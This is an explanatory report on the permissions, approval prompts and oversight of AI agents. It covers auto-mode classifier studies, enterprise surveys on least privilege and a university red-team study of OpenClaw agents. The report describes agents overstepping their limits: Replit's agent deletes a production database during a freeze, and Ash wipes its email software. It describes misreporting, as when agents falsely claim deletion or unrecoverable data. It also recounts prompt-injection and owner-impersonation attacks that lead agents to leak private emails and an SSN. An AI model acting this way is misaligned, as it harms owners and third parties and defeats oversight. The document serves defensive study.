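The first result comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

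The independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), focuses on this weakness, using 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went too far. More than a third of the 253 were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones, compared with 0.4% on ordinary traffic at Anthropic.

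Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. They also tested the classifier as it was in early April, and Anthropic has strengthened it since. The comparison still matters to anyone who gives an agent short, vague instructions, because the classifier then has to infer what the user meant.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It argued that auto mode does better than typical users, and the testers' evidence makes that believable. It did not claim that auto mode beats careful review. In March it had called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still recommended that people check production changes themselves.

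Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People choose their own mode, perhaps based on how risky the work is, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's similar Auto-review mode. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison said he would like more independent confirmation. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher got past auto mode later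 that month in most of a small number of runs.

Comparable figures for other products would show whether any of this is specific to Claude Code. Vaughan (2026) describes UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that also covers Codex and OpenCode, but it measures how agents overstep vague instructions, not how people answer permission prompts.

#### When the command looks harmless

Neither people nor classifiers can always tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so it might remove only the old build files, or it might remove the source code and the project's history. The permission prompt shows the same command either way, so even a careful reader can't tell from the prompt alone which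 will happen.

Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox without network access and records what happened. A model then compares the effects with the user's request and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe.

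The researchers built this benchmark themselves, and it suits their design. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so it would help little with a command meant to change a live server. But it gives the reviewer better information, which they couldn't get just by paying more attention.

### Watching instead of approving

Someone who turns off the prompts may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic found in February that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

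Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise a competent colleague, and it avoids the many small decisions that wear people out. On this view, a programmer who has switched off the prompts has replaced one form of human oversight with another.

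The figures fit this reading but don't establish it. The Decoder took them to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and even these users interrupt only 9% of turns. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. When Claude sorted the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented damage, but most interruptions probably had more to do with getting the work done.

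Watching an agent also prevents harm only if the user keeps watching and the harm is slow enough to stop. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest run for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch for that long. Summer Yue was following her agent closely when it deleted her email, but she still reached the computer too late. Anthropic has since conceded that this kind of supervision "too is fallible". It depends on users having the skill and attention to notice that the agent is going off course, and it gets harder when they run several agents at once.

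Letting the programmer interrupt the agent seems a fair substitute for permission prompts when the programmer can undo the agent's actions, such as edits to a project under version control. It is a poor substitute when the agent runs a command that takes effect immediately on a live database.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about his progress on X. By his account, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to do nothing without his permission. The agent deleted his live production database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it with a rollback.

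The freeze and the permission rule were only instructions. Lemkin had asked for human approval, but no software held the agent's command for his approval. The agent also had write access to the live database during development work, which violated the principle of least privilege.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Replit began rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases, so that an agent working on the development database could not damage the production one. Masad also said the company was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss without changing the code, and noted that existing backups can restore a project with one click.

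Approval fatigue had no part in this case. A request to delete a live database during a freeze would have stood out from the routine prompts that people click through, and Lemkin would very likely have refused it. Separating the databases is even better than a prompt, because it also protects users who never declare a freeze and those who have stopped reading prompts. Building that separation was Replit's job. Lemkin could have kept his live data elsewhere, but people choose a platform like Replit partly to avoid arranging such things themselves.

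## What companies do with the advice, and why

Companies have security staff, unlike most people who run OpenClaw at home, but many still don't seem to follow the advice. In surveys from 2026, nearly all companies say they have a policy on what agents may access, but only about a third say they limit each new agent to the access it needs. Most of these surveys come from firms that sell security products for agents, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The gap has several plausible causes, which call for different remedies.

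### What companies report

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence Security, which sells security software for agents. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. Another 38% gave new agents broad standing access with periodic reviews, according to TechInformed, which adds that the 94% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident.

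At least 61% of the respondents were confident without practising least privilege, even if everyone who practised it was also confident. The margin of error for a random sample of 202 would be about seven points at most, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Cequence also announced that 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. That figure combines the 29% who reported a measurable business impact with the 36%, more than half of the total, who reported a near miss that they caught before it did material damage. A company with dozens of agents counts toward the 65% even if only one agent acted outside its scope one time.

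Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems, published a larger survey in October. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 62% of its 1,100 IT and security decision-makers agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Illumio also asked them to name their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common answer. Since they could name only two, the others may also define permissions but rely more on other controls.

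Other respondents are less confident than EMA's. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January for Aembit, which sells access management for software. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 74% of them said agents often receive more access than necessary. This doesn't directly contradict EMA's 94%, because people can believe that agents in general have too much access but their own don't. But only 57% of the Alliance's respondents were even moderately confident in how their own organisations limited agents' access.

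Delinea, another vendor of access controls, surveyed employees as well as managers. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports that 99.7% of IT and security leaders had a formal policy on which data AI tools and agents could access. Among employees, 76% said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems.

One survey with no obvious connection to a product comes from Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, and Sounil Yu, who created a widely used framework for planning cyber defences. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes answers from over 300 security professionals, who mostly protected AI with general-purpose security tools they already had. Agents' credentials, the data flowing through agents and the software connecting models to tools were the least likely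 to have controls of their own. Yet the credentials and the data were also the worries respondents named most often. Lack of awareness therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, at least among people who answer surveys about AI security.

### How far to trust the surveys

A vendor can get survey results that favour its product without inventing anything, because it chooses the questions. Cequence asked whether companies check an agent's authorisation at the moment it acts, and Illumio asked about containment. Each vendor found a shortage of roughly what it sells. The shortages may be real, but a company with other good controls can look careless in these surveys.

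The wording of the question greatly affects how common incidents appear. The highest figure in the table comes from an Economist Enterprise survey supported by Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery. The Australian news agency AAP carried the announcement.

| Survey and sponsor | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| EMA for Cequence | 202 | An out-of-scope action with measurable impact | 29% |
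| EMA for Cequence | 202 | The same, or a near miss | 65% |
| Illumio | 1,100 | Any AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 75% |
| Economist Enterprise for Rubrik | over 800 | A "disruptive agent-related incident" | 98% |

The samples also differ. Everyone in the Rubrik survey already ran agents in live systems, while some of EMA's respondents were still evaluating them.

Zeltser and Yu's survey has a different weakness, which is that its respondents volunteered. In July, SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, publicised the survey and asked the security community to contribute. People who volunteer probably think about AI security more than their peers do. Their organisations may have better controls than average, or the respondents may be more aware of what is missing, so it's hard to say which way the results are biased.

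Even a careful survey records only what respondents believe about their organisations. If an IT director wrongly believes that every agent has minimal access, the survey will count that organisation as following the advice.

### Evidence from outside the vendors

Academic studies describe more caution than vendors' headlines do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed agents, and interviewed 20 teams in depth. According to a summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and practitioners restrict agents' autonomy to keep them reliable. These agents predate most of the products in the 2026 surveys, so companies may have loosened the restrictions since. Practitioners were also more concerned with reliability than security, although short runs limit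 the damage whatever the motive.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they supervise agents. It found that 52.3% checked the result once the agent had finished, and 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. Checking afterwards is adequate for unreleased code, but it is too late to stop an agent from deleting a mailbox.

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They sent each candidate an opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a password, key or other credential.

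When Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so this figure doesn't mean that two fifths of companies leave their data open. But one server was a company's internal customer database, put online without authentication by mistake, and anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records. Authentication is a long-established control, so this company fell short of known practice.

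Even servers with authentication often had flaws in it. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the standard for delegating limited access, and found at least one flaw in each. Strict company access controls kept the researchers from testing 316 others, so the 119 probably include few of the best-protected servers. Still, the result shows that a company can adopt the recommended control and remain exposed because the control is hard to implement correctly.

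### What a deployer can find out

Even a conscientious deployer depends on the developer for some information. The clerk's company can see which permissions it has granted its mailbox agent, but it won't know how the developer tested the agent against planted instructions unless the developer discloses it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. Eight of its 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. Of the 240 entries for these items across the 30 agents, 135 had no public information. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders.

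The gaps were largest in the products companies are most likely to buy. Two thirds of the safety entries for business workflow agents were empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight items, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information for only one. HubSpot, which sells a tool for building business agents, named the firm that tested its product's security but did not publish the method or the results.

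Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the products, so an empty entry doesn't show that a safeguard is missing. Large customers may also receive test reports privately. Staufer's team gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers sent substantive comments.

Developers of tools for building agents often leave the safeguards to their customers. For seven of the 13 business products, the developers described guardrails that customers could set up but no sandboxing or other containment. Customers then have to decide how much protection they need with little evidence about how the agent behaves without safeguards.

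Companies that lack this information have a better excuse for some failures than for others. The clerk's company may have no way to compare how well two agents resist prompt injection, but it can know without the developer's help that an agent with read-only credentials can't delete mail.

### The agent's needs are hard to specify

Least privilege requires someone to know what access an agent needs. A programmer can list the files and services that a conventional program uses, but an agent chooses its own steps, so its needs are much harder to list.

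Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, believes this explains much of what his company's survey found. He told Help Net Security that organisations find it hard to define a new agent's permissions and don't want to disrupt the work that made it useful. They plan to restrict it later, once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

Setting up an agent's access also takes time. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey said handling credentials for a typical agent took one to ten days of engineering work. Another 32% didn't know how long it took. Letting the agent use an employee's existing account takes almost no time, but the agent may inherit access the employee has accumulated over years in several jobs.

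This explanation is convincing when an agent starts work, but less so six months later, when the company could check a record of what the agent has used and remove the rest. It also doesn't explain why access outlasts the agent, because an abandoned agent needs no permissions and nobody has to work out which ones to keep. Yet Cequence says that many abandoned trials left working credentials behind. It doesn't say how many, but 42% of the IT and security leaders in Delinea's survey had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended.

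### Tight controls make agents less useful

Some controls stop an agent from doing its job, as CaMeL did on tasks where the plan had to change. Others take up the time the agent was supposed to save. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that following an agent too closely turned him from someone "benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI". IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* describes a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by Rubrik's research unit, in which over 80% said agents required more manual oversight than they saved in efficiency. If that were literally true, most of these companies would be better off without their agents, so the answers may reflect frustration more than measurement.

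Slow approval can also drive people to avoid controls altogether. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on interviews that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held with 154 executives. Some organisations still used reviews designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking for it. The 76% of employees who told Delinea that they had bypassed approval may include many who faced such delays.

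However, a company that fears large losses can also respond by using agents less. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, sets out a model of this choice. A company decides how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d), and its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the value of the AI, which grows with its capability (θ) and the company's readiness to use it (μ). The second is the growing cost of reorganising work around it. The third is the expected loss from a breach, where the fraction in brackets is the chance of a breach and λ measures its severity. More capable AI also makes a breach worse in this model, because Choi assumes companies give it broader access before they have the controls to contain it.

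If the company spends the most profitable amount on security, and λθ is at least 1, the formula gives a best level of deployment of

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

as long as this is positive. Take a readiness of 6 and a severity of 4. Raising the AI's capability from 1 to 4 then reduces the best level of deployment from 4 to 3, because the extra risk outweighs the extra value. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. But if the company reduces the severity from 4 to 1, by separating its data and narrowing permissions, the best level rises from 3 to 7.

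Good controls can therefore make it profitable to use agents more widely. In Choi's model, lowering λ doesn't make the agent less useful, which is optimistic, because an agent that can't send mail is safer but also less helpful. The model fits best where a company can remove access that the agent never uses.

Two surveys provide some evidence of the caution that Choi predicts. In a survey by Apono, an access-management vendor, 98% of cybersecurity respondents said that security and data concerns had slowed their agent projects, added reviews or reduced the projects' scope, according to 24x7 Magazine's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds*. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that security risk was a major factor in 48.5% of stalled trials in EMA's survey. Collections of incidents caused by careless deployment leave out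 the companies that held back, so they make companies in general look more reckless than they are.

### Competitors are not waiting

In the Economist Enterprise survey, 90% of respondents said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, which the survey's announcement attributed to competitive pressure. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an academic study, is based on interviews with 25 people who monitor organisations for cyberattacks. Many were willing to adopt language models despite their concerns, also citing competitive pressure, and few had deployed the safeguards they recommended. Those safeguards were mostly ways of making the models more accurate or keeping data in-house, so the study provides little evidence about permissions for agents.

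*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The passage refers to companies that develop AI, but a bank or retailer that deploys it could face the same pressure.

Competition doesn't always work against safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing firms, and shows how seeking profit might lead all of them to invest in safety. This seems most plausible when customers can tell which products are safer, but the Agent Index suggests they often can't.

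Competitive pressure has the weakest evidence of any explanation for why companies skip particular controls. People may prefer to blame their competitors for a decision they made themselves. Competition could explain why a company skips a month-long review, but issuing read-only credentials or deleting an old key causes hardly any delay. If companies in a hurry skip the quick controls as often as the slow ones, something other than time pressure is responsible.

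### Other people bear some of the losses

In 2009, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* that ordinary computer users are often right to ignore security advice, because the people who write it tend to ignore the effort of following it. Herley estimated that if every adult internet user in the United States spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, their time would be worth about $15.9 billion a year. He put the direct losses from such fraud at about $60 million a year, so even if the checking prevented them all, the time spent would be worth more than 200 times the money saved.

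Herley's argument fits an employee with an AI agent quite well. The employee spends her own time reading approval requests, while her employer or its customers bear most of the loss if she misses something. Advice that looks sensible in a policy is therefore likely to fail if it adds a minute to every task.

The argument is weaker for organisations. A company can often set up a control once and apply it everywhere, as when one administrator removes delete access from a thousand agents, whereas the users Herley described each had to check every web address themselves. Losses are also larger and more concentrated, since a single agent can empty a customer database, while the fraud Herley considered cost the average user well under a dollar a year.

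The biggest difference is in who pays. Herley's externality is the time that security advisers cost users. With agents, a company can avoid an expense by leaving other people exposed to harm. Suppose a control costs $10,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million loss by two percentage points, from 5% to 3%. It prevents an expected loss of

0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 a year

and so is worth twice its cost. But suppose the company would bear only 30% of the loss, with customers and other businesses bearing the rest. The control then saves the company $6,000 a year. Buying it would leave the company $4,000 worse off, even though it would leave everyone together $10,000 better off. The company has a financial reason to buy it only if it bears more than half of the loss.

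A company in this position can fully understand the risk and still reject the advice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends this reasoning to the extreme case, where a company's spending on checking agents falls to the minimum as the price it pays for unverified failures approaches zero. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example of one firm's agents imposing costs on another.

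These are models and examples, and none of the surveys asked companies what share of a loss they expected to bear. The true share will vary a lot. An agent that deletes its owner's files harms mainly its owner, so externalities can't explain why people leave their own data unprotected. Externalities better explain weak protection of customer records, or weak controls on agents that can reach other organisations' systems.

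### Confidence takes the place of checking

Companies may also reject a worthwhile control because they misjudge the risk. If the company in the example bore the whole loss but believed the control would cut the risk by only half a percentage point, it would value the control at $5,000 and decline to pay $10,000 for it. Increasing its liability wouldn't change that decision, because the company already bears the whole loss.

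Several surveys suggest that companies know less about their AI agents than they think. In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. In EMA's, just over 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. Without such a record, a company has little basis for saying that an agent uses only the access it needs.

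Christopher Steffen, who wrote EMA's report, says that most organisations have policies and express real confidence in them, and that the gap is "between what's written down and what's enforced". For example, a manager might approve a policy of least privilege, hear of no problems, and conclude that people are following it, though it could equally be that nobody is checking.

The surveys can't establish that confidence causes companies to stop checking. Respondents may have given reassuring answers about their own departments while knowing about the problems, or companies may have neglected monitoring because of the cost and become confident later. In a better study, researchers would ask organisations how confident they were, inspect their agents' permissions, and see whether the confident organisations had managed those permissions better.

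### Nobody owns the agent

Many organisations haven't decided who must remove an agent's access when its job ends. When the Cloud Security Alliance asked in January who was responsible after an agent did something unintended, 28% named security or IT, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners, while 15% were unsure. In another Cloud Security Alliance study, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

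When several departments share responsibility for an agent, they can easily miss a control. The sales team that requested the agent may assume that security has checked its permissions. The security team may not know the agent exists, since 47% of EMA's respondents had no automated central inventory of their agents. The engineer who created the credentials may have moved to another job.

Zeltser and Yu's survey links ownership to controls more directly. One in eight respondents said their organisation hadn't yet decided who was accountable for AI security. These respondents were about twice as likely as those whose chief information security officer was accountable to report no dedicated control for any part of their AI systems. The group was small, and companies may lack both an owner and controls because they have only just started using AI.

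Missing ownership is still the best explanation for abandoned credentials. Removing them takes little work and deprives no one of anything useful, so neither competition nor usefulness can explain why companies leave them in place. Missing ownership is probably a less important reason for the broad access agents get at the start, when someone has just asked for the agent and is paying attention to it.

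Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved an agent should be responsible for the outcome, and the security chief for the agent's limits. This gives the person who benefits from the agent a reason to care about any damage it does, but the arrangement works only if the security chief can refuse a request for broad access.

### Liability, audits, insurance and procurement

Liability addresses the externality by making the deployer pay for more of the harm. Courts have already held companies responsible for what their AI systems say. FireCompass' *AI Agent Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer, and a Munich court that held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Both rulings concern false statements, so they leave open how courts will treat an agent that breaks into another company's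 system or deletes a stranger's booking.

Older laws cover some of the damage. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data in proportion to the risk, taking cost into account. Regulators can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for inadequate security, and people harmed as a result can claim compensation. A company that gives its mailbox agent needless access to customer records could therefore face a penalty, even though the regulation has no rule specific to agents.

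The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. A person harmed by defective software can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It gives developers a stronger reason to make agents safe, but it mostly doesn't address deployers' own choices, and the clerk's employer couldn't use it to recover a false payment.

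Some financial regulators are also dealing with the problem of ownership. Nandakumara says that British regulators, through the senior managers regime, and Australia's financial regulator both expect a named person to be accountable for what a firm's AI does. This requirement is easy to meet and could help with abandoned credentials in particular, because somebody would have to answer for them.

An audit can correct misplaced confidence, because the auditor can ask to see an agent's actual credentials, try a forbidden action, and check whether the agent's access ended when its job did. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* describes AIUC-1, a standard with specific technical controls for agents, and contrasts it with broader frameworks such as ISO 42001, which deal with committees and documentation. A company could satisfy one of these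 broader frameworks and still have the gap between policy and enforcement that EMA found.

There isn't yet good evidence that such audits reduce incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory that contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing, says no large, long-term studies compare organisations using specific technical standards with those using broader ones. But he says early adopters report faster purchasing and fewer obstacles to deploying agents in regulated industries. Koyejo co-founded an AI security company, so he has an interest in companies adopting these controls.

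Insurance can reinforce liability but can't replace it. An insurer that covers the company in the earlier example would save only $6,000 a year from the $10,000 control, because that is the company's share of the expected loss. It couldn't afford a discount large enough to pay for the control. If the law made the company liable for the whole loss, the insurer would save $20,000 and could afford the discount. A policy that charges careful and careless companies the same premium would weaken the incentive that liability creates. Some insurers may not want the risk at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

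Without waiting for courts or insurers, large customers can refuse to buy an agent unless its developer supplies test results and enforceable limits. This would be most useful for business products whose Agent Index entries have the most gaps. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, argues that sandboxing, short-lived credentials and full logs should come with the platform and "should not require custom engineering". A developer that builds them in does the work once, and customers too small to negotiate get the same protection. Customers would still have to decide what each agent may do, but they could choose from settings instead of spending up to ten days on credentials.

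## Two weeks of attacks on agents in a university laboratory

Surveys of companies reveal little about how an agent responds to a stranger's request. In early 2026, researchers from Northeastern University and eleven other institutions set up six OpenClaw agents with few restrictions and invited colleagues to attack them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents giving private emails to people who had no right to them, taking drastic action over small problems, and reporting success when they had failed. Published guidance now covers most of these failures, often with controls that would have prevented them.

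### Six agents and twenty attackers

Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a server on the chat service Discord. Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another server. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account and OpenClaw's usual memory files. Every agent could run any shell command and rewrite any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. Some agents had administrator rights.

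Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. The researchers call everyone else a non-owner. Non-owners could message the agents on Discord or by email.

Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. They chose their own methods, which included impersonation, emotional pressure, hidden instructions and requests designed to use up a machine's resources. As in a penetration test, one example was enough to show that a weakness existed, so the paper gives no failure rates. Readers can't calculate them either, because the team didn't document every unsuccessful attempt.

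Ten of the eleven main case studies describe something going wrong, in one case after the two weeks had ended. The other describes Doug teaching Mira how to download research papers. Five more cases cover attacks that the agents at least partly resisted.

People prompted most of what the agents did. OpenClaw's scheduled jobs often malfunctioned during the study, as did a feature that wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check for work. Even after an upgrade fixed some faults, the agents rarely set themselves tasks without explicit instructions. The study therefore provides more evidence about how agents respond to requests than about what they do when left alone.

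### The agent that disabled its own email

Natalie, who was not Ash's owner, asked it to keep secret a made-up password she had emailed to it. Ash agreed, then told her it would "reply silently via email only", but it posted this message in a public Discord channel, which revealed that the secret existed.

Natalie asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email because its setup was incomplete. She rejected its first suggestions and kept pressing, and Ash looked for other methods and offered what it called a "nuclear" one, resetting its entire email account. It asked her to confirm, and she did so twice. Ash then wiped the email software on its machine and lost access to its own mail.

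Ash reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner, Chris, checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. He had to reinstall the software by hand. The next day, Ash wrote about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, under the theme "Nuclear options work".

Shapira and colleagues sometimes describe this as the deletion of the owner's mail server. The loss seems smaller in their detailed account, since the messages survived at the provider and Ash lost only its access to them. Even so, Ash's response was out of proportion to the problem, since Ash could have suggested that Natalie change her password.

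Ash asked a person for approval before taking a drastic step, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend. But it asked Natalie, who wanted the email deleted and wouldn't bear the consequences. Approval protects an owner only if the request goes to the owner, and software can ensure this more reliably than the agent can.

In an ordinary workplace, the false report could do more harm than the reset. Chris quickly noticed that his agent had no email. But if a company's agent wrongly reported deleting a customer's records, the company might tell the customer they were gone, and nobody would have an obvious reason to check.

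### 124 email records for a non-owner

Aditya, another non-owner, got much more from Ash without asking for anything that looked like an attack. During a conversation about lost emails, he rejected each solution that Ash proposed and then accused Ash of violating privacy. Ash apologised. Aditya said time was running out and mentioned that he also needed other people's emails. He then asked for a file listing the ID, sender and subject of every email since the previous day, saying it would be faster for him to filter a list.

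Ash sent him 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text of the emails, Ash sent the contents of nine more unrelated emails.

The request resembled routine technical support, down to the file format. Aditya didn't need to hide an instruction or claim to be the owner. He had also put Ash in the wrong first, which made handing over the list look like making amends.

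The two Claude agents also complied with requests from strangers. Natalie got Doug and Mira to list, create and transfer files on their machines, although none of this served their owner, Andy. When Aditya asked Doug to arrange a meeting with Andy, Doug treated the request as suspicious and refused, but disclosed Andy's private email address in the process.

### The Social Security number

For the next test, the researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner called Danny and put sensitive details in his ordinary correspondence. One email, about a refund for a pair of shoes, contained his Social Security and bank account numbers. Jarvis had declined to send some of this information during setup, so the researchers sent it themselves.

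Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. When a non-owner instead asked for the whole email, it disclosed everything, including the number, the bank account and medical details. In the paper's detailed account, Aditya asked Jarvis for the email's text in a chat, though the summary describes this as forwarding.

Aditya first mentioned Danny and said that his team would be emailing Jarvis about a project. Citing a deadline, he asked for a list of emails from the past 12 hours, and Jarvis listed six. He then asked for the text and a summary of each. The email about the shoes was a shop's reply, and Jarvis included details from Danny's message to give context. When Aditya told Jarvis to double-check the list, it returned all 18 conversations from that period, including one that contained another person's secret.

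Jarvis evidently treated the number as sensitive when the request named it, but not when it was part of a longer text. Software that scans outgoing text could have caught the number both times, because Social Security numbers have a recognisable format. It would have had more trouble detecting the medical details and the secret. Aditya had no right to read any of Danny's mail, so a check on who was asking would have protected all of it, including details Jarvis didn't recognise as private.

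### Impersonating the owner

Ash refused to give a non-owner information about other users and told him to ask Chris. The non-owner then changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that his user ID, which does not change with the display name, was not Chris's, and refused again.

He then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there, and accepted him as Chris based on the name and his tone. On his instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with. He also renamed the agent and gave himself administrative access.

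Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found this route. Someone who tested only the first channel would have concluded that Ash could recognise its owner.

The researchers suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in any channel. This would help, but it still relies on the model to compare the IDs. The harness could do that instead and refuse privileged commands from anyone but the owner. Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent may also work on platforms that don't offer a stable identity, where a solution for Discord wouldn't work.

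After the two weeks, Natalie used the same trick to give Ash a false warning that a named man was planning to harm people, and told it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several of the study's participants wrote to Natalie about it.

### Attacks that failed

The agents did well against obvious attacks. A researcher called Sam tried to get one to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions for agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false warning about lost data. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to publish the update. It also refused when Sam put similar instructions in a photograph of a corkboard, typed a fake command to turn off its safety settings, or used tags that imitated an administrator's. It resisted more than 14 variations.

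Natalie also failed to persuade an agent to forge an email's sender address, even though she presented it as a friendly technical challenge. Jarvis, which had given Aditya the bank account number, refused to change it for him. Aditya pointed out that Jarvis could access the storage where the email was kept and argued that its designers must have intended it to make such corrections, but Jarvis would use only the email system's proper interface.

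In these cases the request itself contained signs of wrongdoing, such as forgery, tampering or an order to ignore the rules. The requests for email lists had no such signs. They were wrong because Aditya wasn't entitled to the information, and an agent can't learn that from the wording. This may be why his plain questions succeeded where Sam's encoded messages failed.

One kind of planted instruction did work, however. A non-owner called Negev persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in memory. Negev could edit the document online, and he later added special holidays with their own rules, including an "Agents' Security Test Day" on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When he reminded Ash to check the constitution, it sent Flux a manipulative email. It also removed people from the server because Negev had added them to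 a list of banned members, and it shared the link with Jarvis without being asked. Unlike Sam's instructions, which came from outside and demanded obedience, Negev's were in a document that Ash already treated as its own rules.

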